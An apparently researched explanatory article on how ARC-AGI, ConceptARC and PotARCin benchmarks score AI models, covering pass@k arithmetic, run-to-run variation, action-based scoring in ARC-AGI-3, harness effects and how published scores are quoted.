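Beger and colleagues ran o3, Claude and Gemini three times on the first task for each of the benchmark's 16 concepts to see how much the scores varied from run to run. These tasks had 48 test inputs in total, so each model produced 144 answers. The models worked from text at medium effort, without Python.

On average, o3 solved 74.3% of the test inputs, Gemini 68.8% and Claude 61.1%. The models differed more in consistency. o3's three runs were either all right or all wrong on 81.3% of test inputs, compared with 72.9% for Gemini and 52.1% for Claude. That left o3 with mixed results on 9 of the 48 test inputs, Gemini on 13 and Claude on 23.

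These figures are enough to calculate pass@2 exactly, even without the results for each test input. The table shows how much credit the counting estimate gives a test input after three runs.

| Correct runs out of three | Credit toward pass@1, in thirds | Credit toward pass@2, in thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

The credit differs only when the results are mixed, and then always by one third. So, for 48 test inputs:

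pass@2 = (correct answers + test inputs with mixed results) / 144

For o3, this is (107 + 9) / 144, or 80.6%. Similarly, subtracting the mixed test inputs instead of adding them gives the all-2 rate.

Calculating pass@3 also requires the number of test inputs that a model solved in all three runs, which the published figures only narrow to a range. Each of o3's nine mixed test inputs had one or two correct answers, so they account for 9 to 18 of its 107 correct answers. The remaining 89 to 98 come from test inputs that it solved in all three runs, so their number must be a multiple of three. This means o3 solved 30, 31 or 32 test inputs every time. Adding the nine mixed ones gives a pass@3 of 39 to 41 out of 48, or 81% to 85%.

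| Model | Correct answers | Mixed test inputs | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | all-2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 107 | 9 | 74.3% | 80.6% | 81–85% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 13 | 68.8% | 77.8% | 79–85% | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88 | 23 | 61.1% | 77.1% | 77–92% | 45.1% |

A second run adds 16 points to Claude's score and six to o3's, so o3's lead shrinks from 13 points at pass@1 to less than four at pass@2. If both runs must succeed, the lead grows to 23 points. With three runs, the order of the two models is unknown, because o3 solved between 39 and 41 test inputs at least once, and Claude between 37 and 44.

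Part of Claude's inconsistency may come from how it formatted its answers. Beger and colleagues marked a grid wrong if it was not in the requested format, for example if the model put brackets around the rows or separated them with slashes. When they rescored the full test and accepted such answers, Claude's score on text without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, while o3's and Gemini's scores did not change. Nearly a third of Claude's failures in this setting were therefore correct grids in the wrong format.

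If Claude used the right format in some runs and not in others, a second attempt would partly give it another chance to follow the formatting instructions. People didn't have this problem, because they drew their answers in an editor. On the full test, accepting other formats cuts o3's lead over Claude from 17 points to less than five, about as much as a second attempt does on the smaller set. The researchers did not report the repeated runs under the looser rule, so it is unclear how much the two effects overlap.

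The small set seems to be about as hard as the whole benchmark, since each model's average on it is within three percentage points of its score on all 480 test inputs. But the 48 test inputs come from only 16 tasks, and a different choice of tasks could change the results. Beger and colleagues calculated their 95% intervals, such as 71% to 78% for o3, by resampling the three answers to each test input, so the intervals reflect variation between runs but not the choice of tasks.

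The repeated runs suggest that o3's four-point lead over people on the full test was not just due to luck in a single run. The gain from a second run equals the average variance of a single run's outcome, about 0.06 per test input for o3. Over 480 test inputs, that gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 points for the score of one run.

### With three attempts, people move ahead

After three attempts, people had solved 91% of the test inputs, compared with 81% to 85% of the smaller set for o3. This reverses the order found at one attempt.

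Adding o3's gains from the repeated runs to its score on all 480 test inputs makes the comparison fairer. There is no figure for people after exactly two attempts on ConceptARC, but in H-ARC the second attempt produced a little over three quarters of the gain from the second and third attempts combined. If the same share applied to the 18 points people gained on ConceptARC, they would score about 87% after two attempts.

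| Attempts | People | o3, 48 test inputs | o3, all 480 test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 74.3% | 77.1% |
| Two | about 87% (estimated) | 80.6% | about 83% (estimated) |
| Three | 91% | 81–85% | 84–88% (estimated) |

On these estimates, people are already ahead with two attempts. Given two more attempts, they solved about two thirds of the test inputs they first got wrong. On the smaller set, two further runs recovered only 27% to 43% of o3's failures.

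The reversal is likely but not certain, because only 16 tasks were tested. For o3 to reach 91% on the full benchmark, about 28% of all test inputs would need to have mixed results, assuming half of those had one correct run and half had two. The observed share was 19% (9 of 48), but with so few tasks, the true share could be 28%.

People also had an advantage because they apparently found out when an answer was wrong, while each of o3's runs started afresh. o3 would have to solve 44 of the 48 test inputs to match people's 91%. It failed on the same seven to nine inputs in all three runs, so feedback would have to help it solve three to five of those. Feedback might do so if o3 was repeating a mistake that it would abandon once told, but the repeated runs provide no evidence of whether it would.

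The 73% human score probably covers participants from both Prolific and Mechanical Turk, as the 91% does, although Beger and colleagues mention only Prolific. An early version of their paper gives the number of human tests as about 4,175. The 211 Prolific participants in the 2023 sample, with no more than 17 tasks each, could have completed at most 3,587.

Comparing scores from different numbers of attempts would give a larger gap than any comparison with equal attempts. People's published 91% would appear to put them 14 points ahead of o3's 77.1%, although o3 leads when both get one attempt. Beger and colleagues avoid this by using people's first attempts, and they warn that other ARC studies use pass@2 or pass@3. But they describe H-ARC's 64% as a two-guess score when it allowed three guesses, the same mistake ARC Prize made.

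### Right answers from the wrong rules

The researchers did not consider a correct grid sufficient evidence of understanding, regardless of how many attempts it took. Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, argues in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that most benchmark studies report only accuracy, without testing whether a system gives the same answer when the prompt is repeated or how it reaches its answers.

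In one ConceptARC task, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. The digits are arbitrary codes for colours, so the rule has nothing to do with the middle, but it fits the examples and gives the right answer to the test. Any version of pass@k would count that answer as a success.

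With text input and Python, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The difference is less certain than these figures suggest, because the researchers couldn't classify the rules behind another 19% of people's correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. If they divided in the same proportions as the classified rules, which is more plausible, it would be 9%.

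Requiring both the right grid and the intended rule would remove o3's advantage even at one attempt. By that standard, o3 solved about 55% of the test inputs and people solved between 54% and 68%, depending on how the unclassified rules are counted.

Extra attempts can also reward guessing. In one "horizontal and vertical" task, the examples suggest that the answer must be a line either along the top or down the right side. Beger and colleagues note that a solver who sees this but doesn't find the rule for choosing between the two will be right about half the time. With two attempts, that solver could submit both answers and always succeed. A second attempt is useful when a task is ambiguous, but the examples here determine the answer, so it hides the solver's failure to find the rule.

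The number of attempts also matters when rules are counted instead of grids. In the repeated runs, o3 was consistently right or consistently wrong on 81% of test inputs, but its rule stayed in the same category on only 54%. In its single run with text, medium effort and Python, o3 gave the intended rule for 57% of the 480 test inputs. Across all its text settings, it gave the intended rule at least once for 86%. At least one person gave the intended rule for 99%, but several people answered each test input.

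The researchers also checked whether models depend on the digits that stand for colours. They replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" and ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version of the original benchmark's public evaluation tasks. The model scored 77% and 81% with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols. The researchers reported each run separately instead of combining the two into pass@2. Scores dropped by about 14 points with symbols, while runs on the same version differed by less than four, so one run per version would have led to the same conclusion.

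Mondorf and colleagues used another test of whether a model has learned a rule, one that doesn't require labelling explanations by hand. They generated their tasks with programs, so they could give each task ten test inputs. A shortcut that happens to work on one grid is less likely to work on all ten. The best model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of test inputs. It solved at least one of the ten inputs on 93% of tasks, but all ten on only 23%.

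The ten-out-of-ten standard penalizes careless mistakes as well as shortcuts. Someone who understood every rule but had a 10% chance of a slip on each grid would complete all ten only about 35% of the time. A fair comparison with people on this measure might therefore need to allow a second attempt at each grid.

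## ARC Prize's tests of laboratory models: one run, a spending cap, and the move to interactive games

Money limits ARC Prize's tests of company models, much as labour seems to have limited the Santa Fe study. Its *Official Testing Policy* caps spending at $10,000 for each test on the semi-private tasks, and the published score comes from a single run, never an average. A run is one pass through the whole set of tasks, with two attempts at each test input.

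On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the model receives a task and returns a grid. By default it gets no tools, not even code execution, and ARC Prize is strictest about web search because a search could leak the hidden tasks. ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices. It often tests a model at several reasoning levels, with one run at each. An outside panel of academics, including ConceptARC's co-creator Melanie Mitchell, reviews the policy but doesn't check individual results.

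### How the two attempts are made and scored

ARC Prize publishes its testing code. The instructions, *Testing systems with ARC-AGI* (2024), list separate settings for the number of attempts at each test input and the number of retries when a call to the provider fails. A retry replaces an answer that never arrived, so it doesn't give the model an extra attempt.

The testing software also keeps no memory between requests, so the two attempts are effectively independent runs of the model. Beger and colleagues' strict reading of pass@2 is therefore correct for these tests, though not for contest entries. The second attempt adds very little at temperature 0, the setting in the sample configuration for GPT-4o.

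*ArcMemo* and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* both describe a task's score as the share of its test inputs solved, and the benchmark score as the average over tasks. The solver in the first section's example scored 50% by whole tasks and 75% by test outputs. With this method it would score 83%, the average of its task scores of 1 and 2/3.

Published scores show that ARC Prize gives partial credit. Ten models share a score of 98.5% on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which would be impossible if only whole tasks counted.

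ARC Prize also publishes the models' outputs on the public tasks. Anyone can use them to calculate the all-2 rate and pass@1, which is the average accuracy of the first and second attempts. For the semi-private tasks, it publishes only the combined score.

### What a single run leaves unknown

For a model that scores 70% on ARC-AGI-2's 120 semi-private tasks, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 120) = 0.042

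or 4.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 62% to 78%. Partial credit makes the true error slightly smaller.

This error arises because the score could have been different with another set of 120 tasks or another run on the same tasks. Suppose the model always solves 69 of the tasks, never solves 21, and has an even chance on each of the other 30. Its expected score is 70%, and scores from repeated runs would have a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. Averaging two runs would reduce the total error from 4.2 points to 3.9 but double the bill. Averaging a very large number of runs would reduce it only to 3.5, because the choice of tasks would still matter.

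That is a reasonable defence of using one run to estimate a model's general ability, but it works less well for ranking models. The leaderboard compares models on the same tasks, so luck in the choice of tasks partly cancels out, and luck in the run makes up more of the remaining error.

Testing several reasoning levels adds a small bias if readers look only at the best score. If the model in the example above were equally good at three levels, the highest of three single runs would on average be about two points above its true score. Averaging repeated runs at each level would reduce this bias.

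ARC Prize's rule for checking outside submissions also seems too strict for the size of the benchmark. ARC Prize accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 score only if the results on the public and semi-private tasks are within three points of each other. For a system that scores 70%, the difference between its scores on two random sets of 120 tasks has a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so a system of equal ability on both sets would fail the check about six times in ten. ARC Prize matched the two sets for human difficulty, which should reduce the difference, but only to the extent that the tasks people find hard are also hard for machines.

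### The latest scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The two-attempt scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which covers models up to 20 November 2026. The last column gives the lowest pass@1 consistent with each ARC-AGI-2 score, assuming the two attempts are independent.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Lowest possible pass@1 on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 80% |
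| GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 76% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5% | 94.2% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.5% | 93.3% | 74% |

The last column estimates pass@1 by assuming that every task is equally hard for the model. For GPT-6.2, this gives 1 − √(1 − 0.958), or about 79.5%. Its actual pass@1 is probably much closer to 95.8%, since a model this strong is likely to solve most tasks on every attempt.

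These models all score well above the available averages for people on ARC-AGI-2. Their order means little, because first and sixth place differ by only about three tasks out of 120, and another run could easily change the order. ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates them. The identical 98.5% scores suggest that they fail on the same few test inputs, perhaps because those inputs are ambiguous or have faulty solutions.

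### ARC-AGI-3 counts actions instead of answers

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the goal or the controls, so the player must work them out. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

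A solver gets one play of each game, but learns something from every action. A limit of two answers would make little sense here, so ARC Prize measures how many actions the player needs. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1.15. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. An unfinished level scores zero.

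The game score is an average of the level scores, each weighted by its level number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over games. In this invented five-level game, the model fails to finish the last level.

| Level | Human baseline | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
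| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 1.15 (capped) | 3 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | unfinished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.70 out of 15, or 44.7%. Perfect play on the first four levels would give a game score of at most 10 out of 15, or 66.7%.

ARC Prize has published two versions of the scoring cap. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, so a level can score up to 1.32, but the paper's text and the current rules limit the level score itself to 1.15. The model in the example would score 48.1% under the equation.

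Because fast levels earn extra credit, a model can score 100% without matching people on every level, although ARC Prize has described 100% as requiring this. In a five-level game, a model with the maximum score on the first four levels could use almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the last and still score 100%.

#### The human baseline

ARC Prize sets the baseline for a level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed it, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts, so with four people it is the third-best result. About ten members of the public tried each game in San Francisco, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

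Each level's baseline includes only people who completed that level. On the 25 public games, participants finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. In one game, only two of 14 players completed the last level, and the slower of the two set its baseline. A model that matches the baseline throughout would therefore do better than most participants. As with ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games refers to what a small group can achieve between them.

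As in the ARC-AGI-2 tests, some participants rushed through many games and abandoned the hard ones, apparently because each solved game earned them $5. This time, ARC Prize excluded their sessions from the analysis and counted a play only if it included more than 30 actions.

#### Retries and the action limit

People could play each game only once and couldn't return to completed levels, but they could restart their current level at any time. The benchmark counts all actions on first exposure, including exploratory ones. A failed idea therefore adds to the player's action count, whereas on the older benchmarks it would have used up one of two attempts.

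ARC Prize doesn't count reasoning, tool calls or internal retries as actions, so a model could consider a thousand plans before its next move, much as o3-preview drew many samples before answering. People can also think before they act, but they had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game.

Formatting mistakes also don't count against a model, unlike in the Santa Fe study. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Agent*, the testing software prompts a model again if its structured response is invalid.

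To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that uses more than five times the human median number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible because a level completed that slowly would earn less than 4%. But if stopping the model ends the game, the model also loses the later levels, which carry more weight. A model that needed six times the human median on the first of five levels and matched it on the other four would score about 94% without the limit, but zero if the limit ended the game.

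Any level completed within the limit earns at least 4%, so slow play alone can't explain a lower score. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it must have failed to finish most levels. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, and 0.18% for Anthropic's, Opus 4.7.

### What the model remembers between moves

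A harness is the software that shows the game to a model, sends the model's moves to the game and determines what the model remembers. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps any notes it writes but loses its hidden reasoning after each move.

The effect of the harness became a public dispute in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then ran its model with two features of its own interface. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised old parts of the conversation instead of cutting them off. The new score was 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

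OpenAI's 38.3% doesn't establish that its model was better than Anthropic's Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC Prize's official test. OpenAI's post is titled *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so those two figures probably come from different games. OpenAI doesn't have the semi-private games, so it presumably measured its 38.3% on the 25 public ones.

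It is also unclear which set is easier. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier for both people and AI, while ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private games.

In response, Chollet objected to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were reported clearly.

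ARC Prize had seen the risk of custom harnesses before launch. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game with a harness built by researchers at Duke University, but stayed at 0.0% on another. The researchers had designed the harness around three public games, and its strategy evidently did not carry over to every new game.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

By September, ARC Prize had added a second official condition, the "provider adapter" harness, which uses the model provider's own features for managing memory, such as retained reasoning and compaction for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games.

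| Reasoning level | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

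The adapter added 36 points at the maximum reasoning level and 80 at the low level. By comparison, a second attempt added 12 points for people on H-ARC's evaluation tasks, 16 for Claude Sonnet 4 on the small ConceptARC sample and 6 for o3.

A second play of each game could not have closed the gap. If Astra's expected score with the standard harness is 62.7%, keeping the better of two independent plays of each game would have raised it to at most 86% (1 − 0.373²). It would have reached that limit only if each play scored either zero or full marks, with the same chance of full marks on every game.

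Retaining its reasoning also helped Astra more than increasing its reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The headline overstates the harness's role, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar features in July and scored 38.3%, so those features alone don't produce a near-perfect score. Astra also scored far higher than its predecessor with the standard harness, at 62.7% against 7.8%.

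Which condition is fairer depends on the comparison. The standard harness treats all companies' models alike, and ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. For comparisons with people, the adapter seems closer to the human test conditions, because participants kept their memories throughout a game. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about 52% fewer actions per level on average.

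ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra wrote its own map readers, search programs and planners for the games. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human participants had no code interpreter.

#### Costs above the cap

Each of the twelve runs in the table cost more than $10,000, and together they cost about $359,000 at the listed prices. The testing policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000, and ARC Prize says its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than that. ARC Prize gives no reason for the exception.

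The cap may be left over from the older benchmarks. Before Astra existed, the ARC-AGI-3 paper already put the cost of testing a frontier model at tens of thousands of dollars. Or ARC Prize may have paid less than the listed amounts, since it calculates costs from retail prices but accepts free credits from AI companies.

Runs with the adapter cost less at every reasoning level. Across the public and semi-private games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Even so, Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid each participant about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

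### How the scores are quoted

ARC Prize set up its verification programme partly because companies' own figures were hard to compare. When it announced the programme, it warned that these figures were often based on different tasks and prompts. A company whose model has passed an official test may display a "Verified" badge beside the score. The guidelines cover the badge's size and placement but don't require the company to state the number of attempts, reasoning level or harness.

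The opening of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, 98% on a mathematics benchmark and 100% on a cybersecurity benchmark. It does not mention that Astra's best score in ARC Prize's other harness was 62.7%. According to The Next Web, many people then compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different test condition.

Readers can make the same mistake with ARC Prize's own results table. Its ARC-AGI-3 column lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 with no harness label, although ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label each result. The GPT-6 figure matches the highest of the twelve runs. The table also does not show which harness produced more recent scores, such as 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2.

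The same table puts scores from different numbers of attempts side by side. GPT-6.2's 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 allows two answers per test input, while its 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3 comes from one play of each game, and neither column is labeled with the number of attempts. If a company copies the ARC-AGI-2 score into a table of single-attempt results, that score has the advantage of a second answer. For GPT-6.2, the second answer could add anywhere from zero to 16 points, depending on how consistently the model solves the same tasks.

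## PotARCin: two runs averaged instead of the better of two

The best models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1. Claas Beger, Ryan Yi and Melanie Mitchell, who also worked on the Santa Fe study of reasoning models, returned to its 400 public training tasks to test whether a model that produces the right grid can also use the rule in other ways. In *PotARCin*, published in September 2026, they ran each model twice and averaged the results instead of crediting the better of two attempts.

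### Five tests of the same rule

PotARCin's design builds on *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a test written for people is valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. Otherwise, a model may answer the test questions correctly and still fail closely related questions that any person who passed would get right.

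The table shows the five tests, using the toy rule from the first section (fill the grid with the one colour present).

| Test | What the model must do | Example with the toy rule | GPT-5.4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that carries out the rule | A program that fills any such grid | 73.6% |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five pairs follows the rule | 3 0 / 0 0 with 3 3 / 3 0 does not | 83.8% |
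| Constrained generation | Invent a new pair that follows the rule | 0 7 / 0 0 with 7 7 / 7 7 | 77.2% |
| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks the rule | Change 3 3 / 3 0 to 3 3 / 3 3 | 84.0% |
| Inversion | Find an input that gives a certain output | For 8 8 / 8 8, any grid with a single 8 | 85.1% |

Each test starts a new conversation, so the model can't look back at the program it wrote. Software grades every answer. The program test is stricter than the inversion test because the program has to work on about 300 grids, while inversion involves only one.

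The main measure, full-task accuracy, is the share of tasks on which a model passes all five tests in the same run. It is lower than accuracy on single tests partly because each task gives the model five chances to fail. If GPT-5.4's results on the five tests were unrelated, it would pass all of them on 34% of tasks. It passed all of them on 46.6%, because a task that is easy on one test tends to be easy on the others.

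The five tests also change the ranking. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the lowest accuracy on ordinary output grids, at 63.4%, compared with 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. On full-task accuracy, however, Kimi K2.5 scored 38.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.6%.

### Why pass@2 fits badly

The researchers say they chose not to make pass@2 their main measure because it doesn't apply cleanly to all five tests and because they want to measure competence across several uses of a rule.

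PotARCin doesn't explain why allowing two attempts would be a problem for its tests, but classification is an obvious example. A model that is sure about four of the pairs and unsure about the fifth could submit both possible answers and be certain to pass. Even a model with no idea of the rule could use a spare answer to call all five pairs invalid, which passes 19.1% of the tasks. A second answer is less necessary in constrained generation, because a model that has found two plausible rules can often invent a pair that satisfies both.

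It is also unclear what two attempts would mean for a task made up of five tests. Suppose a model fails only classification in its first run and only editing in its second. It has passed every test at least once, but it has not passed the whole task in either run. It would get credit if the evaluator allowed two attempts at each test, but not if the evaluator allowed two attempts at the whole task.

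The other reason for averaging is that the benchmark is meant to test whether a model has acquired a skill it can reuse. A model that finds the rule in one run and misses it in the next has not acquired one, but pass@2 would give it the same credit as a model that finds the rule both times. The average gives it half the credit. This average is pass@1 for the five-part test.

### 185 tasks, then 188, but only 146 in common

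GPT-5.4 passed 185 of the 400 tasks in one run and 188 in the other. The totals look very stable, but only 146 tasks were the same. It passed 39 tasks only in the first run and 42 only in the second, so it passed 146 + 39 + 42 = 227 at least once. The three ways of counting give:

- average of the two runs: (185 + 188) / 800 = 46.6%
- at least one run: 227 / 400 = 56.8%
- both runs (the all-2 rate): 146 / 400 = 36.5%

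If every task were equally hard, an average of 46.6% would imply that 1 − (1 − 0.466)², or about 71%, of tasks would be passed in at least one of two runs. That is almost 15 points above the actual result. The second run added only about 10 points because GPT-5.4 passes many tasks nearly every time and fails many others nearly every time.

The researchers published the same counts for all five models.

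| Model | Tasks passed in each run | Passed in both | Average | At least one run | Both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 239, 227 | 205 | 58.3% | 65.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 185, 188 | 146 | 46.6% | 56.8% | 36.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 162, 147 | 102 | 38.6% | 51.8% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 160, 141 | 107 | 37.6% | 48.5% | 26.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 76, 89 | 57 | 20.6% | 27.0% | 14.3% |

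Only Kimi and Claude switch ranks when the scoring rule changes. Kimi is ahead on average and when one success is enough, but Claude is ahead, by 107 tasks to 102, when both runs must succeed. Kimi is less consistent, so its score rises more than Claude's when one success is enough and falls more when two are required.

The two models are effectively tied, so the reversal means little. Kimi leads on the average by the equivalent of four tasks, but judging by how often the runs disagree, chance alone gives this difference a standard deviation of about seven tasks. The other gaps between neighbouring models are at least five points under every rule.

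The published 95% intervals are somewhat too narrow for judging how the models would do on other tasks of this kind. GPT-5.4's interval, 43% to 50%, is calculated as if the 800 results were independent, although they include two results for each of the 400 tasks. Averaging each task's two results and treating the 400 tasks as the sample widens the interval to about 42% to 51%.

Consistency alone can also be misleading. MiniMax had the same result in both runs on 87% of tasks, the highest share of the five models, but mostly because it failed 73% of tasks (292) twice. It passed 14% twice. When it failed a task twice, it didn't necessarily make the same mistake both times. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, deals with a similar problem by reporting how often a system repeats its verdict and separating correct repeats from wrong ones.

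### Ten new versions of tasks already passed

Two runs give limited evidence of reliability, so the researchers tested GPT-5.4 further on tasks it had already passed. They picked 50 at random and removed those with very simple rules, such as a single rotation, which left 20. For each remaining task, they made ten new versions of the tests, with new pairs to judge and repair and new outputs to invert. For constrained generation, the model had to keep inventing examples different from its earlier ones. The researchers checked the model's original program on many more grids instead of asking for a new one, and the result never changed.

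GPT-5.4 failed at least one of the ten versions on 15 of the 20 tasks. On 11 of those 15, it failed at least one of the first two new versions.

The figure of 15 out of 20 understates GPT-5.4's ability. The model passed 70% of all the versions, including 60% of those on the 15 tasks where it failed at least once. Each task has ten versions with four fresh tests each, so a solver has 40 chances to make an error. Someone with a 2% chance of error on each test would, on average, fail at least one version on 11 of the 20 tasks. But that person would pass about 92% of the versions, so occasional errors don't explain GPT-5.4's 70%.

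The new versions don't seem to be the main cause either, since most of the failures look like ordinary variation between runs. In another experiment, apparently on the same 20 tasks, the researchers repeated the tests ten times with the same random seed. GPT-5.4 failed at least one of the five tests in 25.5% of trials, so it passed all five in 74.5%. New versions therefore lowered its pass rate by only about five points, though the comparison isn't exact, because the program stayed fixed in one experiment and constrained generation became harder.

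The researchers used the repeats to check whether five different tests reveal more failures than one test taken five times. Five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for a typical test repeated five times. They call this the central practical argument for testing a rule in several ways. The advantage is modest and is based on 20 tasks. Without constrained generation, it shrinks to 15.0% for different tests against 14.4% for repeats.

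### Reliability against a second answer

The choice of measure depends partly on how someone would use the model. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, treats success in at least one of three runs as a sign of capability, the average as the performance to expect from one run, and success in all three as reliability. By these definitions, GPT-5.4 is capable of passing at least 57% of the tasks, but a user who runs it once should expect it to pass 47%. A second run helps that user only if they have some way to tell which answer is right.

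The higher figure is still useful to a developer. As Milletarì and Kundu explain, the gap between the scores for one attempt and several reveals solutions that a model can produce, but not consistently. Further training could make those solutions more frequent, although the gap doesn't predict by how much.

Later models have also been inconsistent. In the auditing study by Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 69% of tasks in an average run, 60% in both of two runs and 44% in all eight runs.

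The best argument for allowing a second answer is that some puzzles have more than one reasonable solution, and this is also true of some in *PotARCin*. One of its tasks uses three-by-three grids in which each row has one grey cell, whose position determines the row's colour. An earlier program for generating new examples of this task extends the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. The extension fits the original examples, but a solver would have little reason to guess it. When the researchers checked the models' programs against examples from such broader generators, accuracy fell to roughly 3%.

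The researchers kept new examples close to the originals, which reduces ambiguity without giving credit for a lucky second run. This can't eliminate ambiguity, and they acknowledge that a pair the benchmark labels invalid may follow another rule that also fits the examples.

Ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the failures. The researchers looked at cases where a model's program solved a task's original examples and test, but the model failed another test of the same task. If the model had used a different but reasonable rule, its program should agree with its answer to the failed test. The two agreed in only 21% of these cases. This isn't conclusive, because each test starts a new conversation, and a model could use one reasonable rule for the program and another for the next test. In that case, though, allowing a second answer would hide the inconsistency that the benchmark is meant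 to detect.

The average is therefore the better main measure for this benchmark. Pass@2 remains reasonable for ordinary output grids, where a solver who notices an ambiguity can submit both solutions.

### What limited the runs

The Santa Fe study was limited because people had to read thousands of written rules. In PotARCin, software did the grading, and the main cost was running the models. Each task requires six requests, five for the tests and one for the ordinary output grid, so one run over the 400 tasks takes 2,400 requests per model, and two runs take 4,800. Ordinary pass@2 would take about 800.

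To save money, the researchers generally used low reasoning effort and restricted the study of new versions to one model and 20 tasks. On P-ARC, a set of 50 new tasks that the team wrote by hand, Claude Opus 4.6 used about twice as many tokens as Gemini or GPT-5.4, after adjusting for price. Testing it also took about three times as long, with a single test taking up to an hour. This initially restricted the evaluation, and the researchers completed a second run later.

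Reasoning effort can affect scores more than the number of attempts does. In one run on the 400 public tasks with no thinking budget, Claude's full-task accuracy was 21.8%, almost 16 points below its usual average. Counting the better of two runs instead of their average would raise its usual score by 11 points. The low-effort scores may therefore understate what these models could do with more computing power.

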